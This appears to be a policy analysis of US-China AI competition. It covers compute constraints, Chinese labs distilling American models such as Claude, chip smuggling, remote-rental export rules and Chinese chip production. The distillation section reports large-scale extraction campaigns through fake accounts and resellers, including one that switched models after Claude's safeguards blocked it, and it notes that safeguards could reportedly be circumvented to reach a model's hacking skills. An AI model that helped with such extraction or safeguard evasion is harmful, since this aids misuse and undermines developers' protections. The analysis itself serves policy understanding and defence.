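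The best recent example of Chinese efficiency is Kimi K3, which is reportedly 2.5 times as efficient as K2. One change let each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers, and in Moonshot's experiments this matched the usual design with 20% less training compute. But K2 had come out a year earlier, and the formula assumes that every lab's algorithms improve about threefold a year, so by that standard Moonshot only kept up with the field.

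### Evidence that would settle the question

A Chinese lab's spending can help show whether it is short of chips or short of money. Huxiu reported that Liang told investors he would like to spend the money from DeepSeek's first funding round, about 50 billion yuan, within half a year if possible. If DeepSeek still has most of the cash long afterwards, the supply of chips is probably holding it back. If it quickly builds a large cluster and has to raise more, money is the tighter limit. Rental prices could also help to show which limit matters more, because if a Chinese lab pays far more than an American one to rent the same chip, the restrictions are raising its price.

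The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reports Moonshot's forecast that its release interval would at least double without overseas compute. If each new model needs a fixed amount of compute, the forecast implies that at least half of Moonshot's supply is abroad. Losing that supply would provide another test of whether compute sets Moonshot's pace. If Moonshot found no replacement and still released an equally large improvement on time, compute could not have been the limit.

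The sizes of the next training runs would be more informative than any forecast. Labs that publish open weights often disclose enough for outsiders to estimate how much compute they used in training. If the largest Chinese runs in mid-2027 are no bigger than K3's while American ones have grown fivefold, the predicted lag under the formula would be about seven months longer than in mid-2026. Without a crackdown on distillation, a lag that long would be strong evidence that compute is the main constraint. If a crackdown is under way, a lag that hasn't grown would be easier to interpret than one that has, because it would mean Chinese labs had kept up with less compute and less distillation.

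## How much Chinese progress comes from American models

American companies and officials have accused at least eight Chinese labs of distilling American models without permission. The evidence that the labs did this is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence on how much it helped them. Whether stopping it would slow them down depends on how much it helps.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

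In the original form of distillation, published in 2015, a student model learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. At each step, the teacher gives every possible next token *v* a probability p_T(v), and training adjusts the student's own probabilities p_S(v) to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v), summed over all tokens *v*

A competitor that only buys answers usually sees just the token *w* that the teacher chose at each step, so it can only minimise −log p_S(w), where p_S(w) is the probability its own model gives to *w*. This is ordinary training on model-written text. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) therefore describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data.

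A student model learns style and format from a teacher model's finished answers. It can also learn how to break up a problem and check its steps if it trains on reasoning traces, the working that the teacher writes before it answers. A lab can also have the teacher grade answers, and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric in this way. Other labs had Claude write practice tasks.

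Distillation saves the most computing early in reinforcement learning. A model that solves a type of task 1% of the time needs 100 attempts, on average, to produce one success to learn from. If worked solutions from a teacher model raise its success rate to 20%, it needs only five attempts, a twentieth of the computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post that is otherwise sceptical about distillation, agrees that it gives models a fast start on reasoning.

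In the R1 paper, DeepSeek tested how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's output. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on a 2024 mathematics contest after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning. American companies now mostly hide their models' reasoning, so a competitor copying Claude should expect a smaller gain.

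### What copying leaves out

If a model such as Claude refuses to write an attack on a browser, a model distilled from its answers can't copy one directly. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over.

A model's answers also reveal little about how the developer built it. They don't show its architecture, its mixture of training data or the experiments that failed, and they don't provide a data centre or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

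Pre-training needs far more text than anyone is known to have copied. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July 2026. If each contained 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 23 to 230 billion tokens. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on about 35 trillion, so Moonshot's total would be less than 1% of the data in a pre-training run of that size. It could still matter in post-training, which uses much less data and can benefit a lot from a small amount of good data.

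Chinese labs get some help from American models in ways other than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop training environments, internal infrastructure and ideas for model architecture. Blocking Alibaba's accounts would remove that help too, although an engineer can switch to another coding assistant more easily than a lab can replace a collection of reasoning traces.

Distillation doesn't necessarily keep a lab behind the one whose model it copies. Lambert points out that a student model can outperform its teacher, and a lab can keep improving the student with its own reinforcement learning after training it on the teacher's answers.

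### The allegations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of it, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack that sent Gemini 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

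Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, first on February 23 and then in September.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
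| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, up from about 16.5 million in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The later figure for Alibaba is five times as high, although the two periods overlap by two months. Either traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic later found many exchanges it had missed.

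The counts also include exchanges that never became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers to customers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic identified the labs partly from network addresses and from account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic competes with these labs and cites their copying as a reason for export controls, arguing that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls don't work. But the accusations are specific, other companies have made similar ones, and inventing them would be a serious risk for a company about to go public.

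The US government's statements are less consistent. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged their models did not replicate the full capabilities of the originals. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as core to the Chinese companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

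Part of that advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on data from a list of American models. That list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with their broader conclusion, which they draw from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

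Chinese commentators say that American companies are trying to stop others from using a normal technique. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", as Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Distillation is common, and Anthropic distils its own models into smaller ones, but it objects to others distilling its models covertly and without permission. In September it also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

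### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot denied it and credited its own changes to Kimi K3's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

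Fable 5 is unlikely to have contributed much to K3, because Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A government order also kept Fable 5 switched off for everyone for at least two weeks of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training, but could hardly have used them to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

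Anthropic's September account doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable in Z.ai's campaign. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic it describes, nearly all requests went to Opus, an older line of models. The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, and they may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. Moonshot's denial is more believable for Fable 5 than for American models in general.

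### Why some researchers think distillation matters less

Lambert wrote just after K3's launch that distillation had contributed to the model "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought K3 showed that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A lab can both invent a better architecture and copy a competitor's answers. K3's new architecture lets it learn more from each calculation, while copied answers would affect what it learns in post-training. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3, but that figure also includes changes to its "data recipes", so some of the gain may come from distillation. Lambert was judging the finished model, and he did so two months before Anthropic reported 23 million exchanges.

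Comparing the labs gives his view some support. Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges by Alibaba as by Moonshot between May and July. Yet in July Lambert ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among the leading labs' models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max eighth. If the amount copied mostly determined quality, Alibaba's model should have ranked higher. This is only a rough test, because the data Alibaba collected in June and July would have gone into later models, and Moonshot may have chosen its questions more carefully.

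Other sceptics expect Chinese labs to recover from a cut-off. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts "a temporary setback" for labs that rely on distillation, mainly the independent ones. Big companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products, and Chinese data suppliers would meet the rest of the demand. It seems plausible that suppliers could provide sample solutions and graded answers, which people can write. But the independent labs have the least money to buy this data, and they include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which make some of China's best models.

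### Indirect evidence

Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on hacking tests, although it matches them on many ordinary benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, explains the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The government testers had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured skills that a distilled model could hardly have learned from those answers.

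A simpler explanation is that K3 is several months behind and that the gap shows most on hard tasks. American models had made an unusually large jump in hacking that spring. Chinese models also do worse on some difficult tests that American models don't refuse, which filters can't explain. K3 fell short of a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did badly on a secret programming test. If Anthropic is right that reasoning learned from one subject helps with others, missing examples should also matter less than The Decoder suggests.

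According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai made hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. The attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards, so Z.ai switched to another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.2 had scored below K3 on hacking in July, but by October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This improvement may show that copying a particular skill works, or that practising on hacking exercises works wherever the solutions come from.

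The timing of Chinese progress also suggests that copying may have helped. The best Chinese model was about seven months behind the frontier in November 2025 and about five months behind in July 2026, while reported copying grew enormously. But Moonshot built a much larger and more efficient model over those months, reportedly with Nvidia chips rented abroad, and either the size or the efficiency could have shortened the lag. DeepSeek R1 was even closer to the frontier in January 2025, before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted.

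The most direct sign that safeguards slow a Chinese lab is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which a source blamed partly on those safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation in June and added another protection on September 1, which fits a delay to a model planned for November. The model's size could also explain the delay. Z.ai had routinely used Claude to grade outputs, filter data and write tasks. Losing such a tool causes delay while engineers replace it, even if the next model ends up just as good.

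### How American companies guard their models

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs generally reach it through resellers that hide who the customer is. Blocking individual accounts therefore achieves little. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all at once. It can also require proof of identity from customers who seem to be reselling access or working from unsupported countries.

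The volume of traffic helps reveal distillers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic also looks for thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. A patient distiller could spread its questions more thinly, and might need fewer. In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected, so blocking most of the traffic might not remove most of the benefit.

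For that reason, companies also try to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Fable 5.1 limits how new accounts can edit a conversation to expose more of the reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. But a company that mistook an honest customer for a distiller would be deliberately selling that customer worse answers.

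A lab can also buy records of conversations that other people had with an American model. The model's provider then sees an ordinary customer, and the copying happens later. Providers can expose the resellers by sharing information, because the same resellers often serve several labs and sell access to several American models. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

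After Kratsios's April memo, the White House planned to warn American companies about distillation attempts, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. Those labs mostly risked losing accounts they could replace, and the administration later held back from blacklisting them.

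### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

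The reported reason was concern about hacking, not distillation. Another American company had warned officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking skills. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic was selling a Fable model to the public again by September 1.

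Commerce relied on two legal powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown raises several doubts about whether these powers reach so far:

- Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered only model weights.
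- In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.
- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.
- The military intelligence power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

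Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If the courts accepted Commerce's reading, the government could punish unlicensed access as an export violation. Today the main remedy is for a company to enforce its terms of service. The threat of punishment might deter resellers with assets in the United States. It would be less effective against Chinese labs that already hide their identity, and a blanket rule like the June order would also shut out millions of honest customers.

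### How to measure distillation's share

The best test would be for a Chinese lab to post-train the same base model three times. The first version would use all the lab's usual data. The second would leave out everything that came from American models. The third would replace the missing data with the lab's own, produced within a fixed budget and number of months. An independent tester would then compare the three on private tasks.

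Suppose the version without American data scored three points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so the loss would equal about two and a half months of progress. If the version with replacement data scored only one point lower, a lasting cut-off would cause a delay of less than a month, plus the time spent making the data. People who want to separate homegrown from US-derived capability, as tilmanr and Schaeffer do, need both figures, but most people in the public debate don't distinguish between them.

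No Chinese lab has a reason to publish such a result, but American companies could produce a substitute. Anthropic could train an open-weight Chinese base model on different amounts of Claude's output and report how much the model improved with each amount. It has already done research of this kind but describes the gains only as "significant." OpenAI and Google could repeat the experiment with output from their own models.

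American companies could also give CAISI dated records of the labs they detected and blocked. CAISI could then check whether a lab's next model improved less after it lost access. ByteDance would be a useful comparison, because a manager there says its main research team decided against distillation, and neither Anthropic nor the security agencies have named the company. Hidden markers in an American model's answers might appear in a later Chinese model and prove that its developer had used those answers, but they wouldn't show how much the answers had improved the model.

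## How Chinese labs get American chips despite the rules

Chinese labs still rely heavily on American chips and have obtained many of them in ways that US rules forbid or long did not cover. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access at a hearing on December 3, 2026. In the transcript published by Hendrix, he mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese companies have also bought chips openly through foreign subsidiaries. Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers moved, but the evidence on subsidiaries and rented chips comes mostly from individual cases and companies' own warnings.

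### Smuggled chips

Advanced chips usually travel inside servers. The buyer often looks like an ordinary data-centre business in a country where the sale is legal, but the stated final destination of the servers is false.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

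Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, including a share of the server, they would be worth about $20 billion. The two cases together cover less than $3 billion, even if every server in the New York case went to China. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high.

### The Megaspeed case

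The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres, involve much more money. US officials are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of which may have supplied China, while The Information reported more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Those sums would buy about 230,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. If all of them went to China, Megaspeed alone would account for at least a third of Epoch's median.

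Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress on December 1 that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Two days later he told the Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his past statements, he answered that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

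Huang described warning signs at Megaspeed. He learned in 2024 that the government was investigating the company. Nvidia later inspected its data centres and got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard about the investigation.

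Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the most serious allegations remain unproved. The reported totals mostly cover what Megaspeed bought, and the public evidence doesn't establish how much of it went to China. In late November 2026 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to Stanciuc. This is stronger evidence of diversion, but it doesn't show who sent the chips there or whether the original buyer knew. No one has shown that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler, and Huang testified that it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

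Some of the chips may also have stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies rented them, which was generally legal until November 2026. To find out, an investigator would have to find the servers, match them to Nvidia's sales records and establish who used them and when. The case already shows that enforcement has depended heavily on a seller checking its own customers. Nvidia could ask to look inside the boxes and stop selling more, but only after Megaspeed had received its chips.

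### Subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company could once get chips without smuggling by having them delivered to its own subsidiary in Malaysia. The October 2023 rules closed this route by requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to the trade-law summary *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced that arrangement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, companies could not tell which requirements still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were also unsure about parts of the rule that had only restated older BIS guidance. A seller could therefore argue that a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary was an ordinary Malaysian customer.

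BIS rejected that argument in guidance on May 31, 2026. A seller needs a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips never leave Malaysia. The guidance is BIS's interpretation of existing rules, and BIS uses it to warn sellers that it may treat an unlicensed sale as a violation. It doesn't recover chips that subsidiaries bought during the year of confusion.

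There is no public estimate of how many they bought. Epoch AI's count of about a million H100-equivalents owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 is probably an upper limit, since it counts chips by owner and should include those held by subsidiaries abroad. The true number must be much lower, because that million also includes Chinese-made chips and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally at home.

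The guidance covers only buyers with a Chinese parent company. A Malaysian or Indonesian company with local owners could still buy the same servers and rent them to a Chinese lab.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting the chips remotely was legal under BIS guidance. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received only the results of its calculations, not the chips.

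The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The seller did not need an American licence to sell the chips to Indonesia, and INF Tech never owned them.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way when it moved to restrict the practice. Moonshot's own forecast suggests that it gets at least half of its compute abroad. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate for training Kimi K3 is 50,000 GB300s for about five days. That is 250,000 chip-days, or roughly 2,800 chips for three months. A lab therefore doesn't need a giant foreign data centre to train a flagship model, though experiments and inference would add to the total.

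### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The remote-access rule controls the supply of chips rather than directly banning their rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

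This applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including when chips arrive for a permitted use and are later transferred to serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

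Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so a company like ByteDance can keep using chips abroad to recommend videos.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Commerce considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. But buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt on condition of monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The licence requirement may affect smugglers more than the limit on renting does, because BIS can now examine a buyer before the servers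 leave.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives about 760 chips.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. US rules calculate TPP using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia rates each GB300 chip at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The limit is therefore reached with 200 chips, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

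| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Their combined 16-bit speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,400 | 760 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 | 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 330 | 760 |
| GB300 (2025) | 60,000 | 200 | 510 |

The last column shows that the limit is stricter for the GB300 than for older chips. Much of its higher TPP comes from very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which helps with inference but is harder to use in training. A lab that trains with 16-bit numbers gets about a third less computing power from 200 GB300s than from 760 H100s.

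SpaceX's Colossus 2, a frontier cluster with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is about 1,450 times as large as the limit. A lab using 200 GB300s would need about 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years, to train Kimi K3. To finish in three months, it would need 14 times the limit. The older Blackwell chips in the Indosat deal, at roughly 40,000 TPP each, would have totaled about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit.

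Training a small model is still feasible. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took under two months and would have taken about five on 760 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. But V3 dates from December 2024, and a lab that wants to compete in 2027 needs far more computing power.

Law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit on computing power covers all of an operator's Chinese customers together or each one separately. Morrison Foerster refers to power provided to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, which suggests a combined limit. Wiley refers to power provided to "an entity", which could mean a limit for each customer. In that case, one data centre could host ten Chinese tenants, each just below the limit. BIS may settle this after the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

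Under either reading, a lab could rent 700 H100s from each of a dozen unconnected companies. That would give it 8,400 chips, but they would not form a single cluster for pre-training. If the lab connected the sites well enough to attempt pre-training across them, they might count as linked. Separate sites would be more useful for serving customers, small experiments and much of reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

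### What an operator must know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a host can't protect itself by never asking who its customers are. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them directly and indirectly.

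That is manageable when Tencent rents a building under its own name, but much harder when a Singapore start-up with no obvious Chinese owner rents the chips and resells time on them to a lab in Beijing. The host may need to trace several layers of customers. It may also have to check what the chips are doing, since a Chinese company could describe a training cluster as a recommendation system. Power use and network traffic might help distinguish the two, but the host would have to examine them and might lose a large customer by doing so.

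BIS's licence terms for certain chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, already required the recipient to screen remote users. The November rule applies similar checks to many more companies. Most are foreign, and many will never have applied to BIS for anything.

The agency is small for this job. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Even several more officers could inspect only a fraction of the data centres in Malaysia alone, and finding the right servers in the right place does not show who is using them remotely. New licence applications for five countries will also take up staff time.

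BIS also seems unenthusiastic about the rule. It said in its press release (BIS 2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS will still have to answer companies' questions about what the rule means.

Technology might help enforce the rules. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps locate its chips. The tool could reveal that a server had been moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, if the owner can't switch the tool off. It would not by itself identify a Chinese lab using a server that had stayed in Malaysia.

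### Hosts beyond American reach

Once a data centre in Jakarta has its chips, its operator can ignore a letter from Washington more easily than an operator in Virginia can. The main threat against the Jakarta operator is losing access to future shipments of advanced American chips. A cloud company that plans to expand for ten years has to take that seriously, but a shell company set up for one cluster and one customer doesn't, because its owners can try again under another name.

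Washington can also pressure the host's government. The US Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the rule lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as possible penalties, according to Stan. But governments in Southeast Asia also trade heavily with China, and Beijing opposes the rule. On November 17 the Chinese Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

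Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. The limit on renting is the same in France as in Malaysia, but enforcement differs. New chips for Malaysia now generally need a licence because of their destination, so BIS can ask about the customer before delivery. Most of western Europe has no such requirement, so BIS depends on the exporter or the data centre to recognise that a Chinese lab will use the chips. But big European hosts may be more careful than a new company in Southeast Asia, because they buy a lot of American equipment and have a reputation to protect.

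The rule may also be open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals significant but contestable. BIS would find it hard to punish a host for renting out chips in 2025, because its own published opinions had said that this was not an export. Its position on future deals looks stronger, because the new requirement covers the supply and use of the chips, and BIS has long controlled goods according to their use.

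Early behaviour suggests that large companies will mostly comply. Within days, Tencent began withdrawing from contracts it had already paid for, although existing services had until February. It has shareholders, foreign business and much to lose from American sanctions. Small labs with few assets abroad have less to lose, and they also rent the most.

### What a leaky control still does

Export controls can achieve what their supporters want even if some chips get through, because evading them means getting less compute for the same money, and getting it later. The price of smuggled chips has to cover payments to intermediaries and the risk of seizure. Buyers can't count on repairs or on getting another thousand identical chips next month. A lab that rents chips from several small hosts has to spend engineers' time moving data and software between them.

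The formula that relates compute to the lag gives a rough estimate of how much losing foreign rentals would set a lab back. Suppose a lab rents half of its compute abroad and loses all of those rentals. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, halving the lab's supply eventually adds ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years to its lag, or about three months. If the lab replaces half of what it lost by renting small amounts or finding careless hosts, it has three-quarters of its original supply, and the added lag is ln(1/0.75) / ln 15 = 0.11 years, or a little over one month.

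So a control that stops half of the rentals has some effect, but less than half that of a control that stops them all. The effect would also be hard to see in the data, because a single good release can move the measured lag by three months. The case for a partial control is weaker if evasion gets easier with practice. A network of shell companies that takes a year to build in 2027 will be ready for use in 2028, and honest hosts will have lost customers to dishonest ones in the meantime.

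### Figures that would show the routes closing

The number of smuggled chips added to China's stock each year is a more useful measure of smuggling than the total. Smuggled chips keep working for years, so Epoch's total of 660,000 will not fall quickly even if the trade stops. If far fewer smuggled chips arrive in 2027 than in 2025, and Chinese buyers pay a rising premium over the American price for banned chips, smugglers are probably having more trouble. If the premium rises while volumes grow, that would only show that demand is strong.

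Comparing customs records with electricity use could reveal missing servers. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents delivered to Malaysia would need about 110 megawatts. If the data centres meant to house them had only half that much power, and the servers weren't in storage, many would have gone somewhere else.

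Purchases by overseas subsidiaries should appear in company accounts and in BIS's licence decisions. Since the May guidance, a Chinese group that reports a large new Nvidia cluster abroad should either have a licence or be under investigation. If BIS published how many of these licences it grants, outsiders could tell whether this route has closed or officials have reopened it.

The first useful evidence on rentals should come soon after February 17, 2027. If Chinese tenants leave, hosts in Malaysia and Singapore should have empty racks, and rental prices there should fall relative to US prices. A sudden increase in customers renting just under 760 H100s' worth of computing power would suggest labs were splitting their orders. BIS could look for this if it required non-American hosts to report their largest customers each month, as it already requires reports on chips sent to American companies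 in the five countries.

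## Whether China can make enough chips of its own

If American chips become harder to smuggle or rent, Chinese labs will depend more on chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Chinese companies are behind in most steps of chip production, and the worst shortage for now is of memory.

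### Designing the chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions because inference has two stages. A chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which mostly takes calculation. It then writes the answer token by token and keeps rereading the model's weights, so memory speed matters more. The 950PR is for the first stage and uses a cheaper kind of memory, which it reads at 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has the same processor but uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 4 terabytes a second, which suits it better to writing answers and to training.

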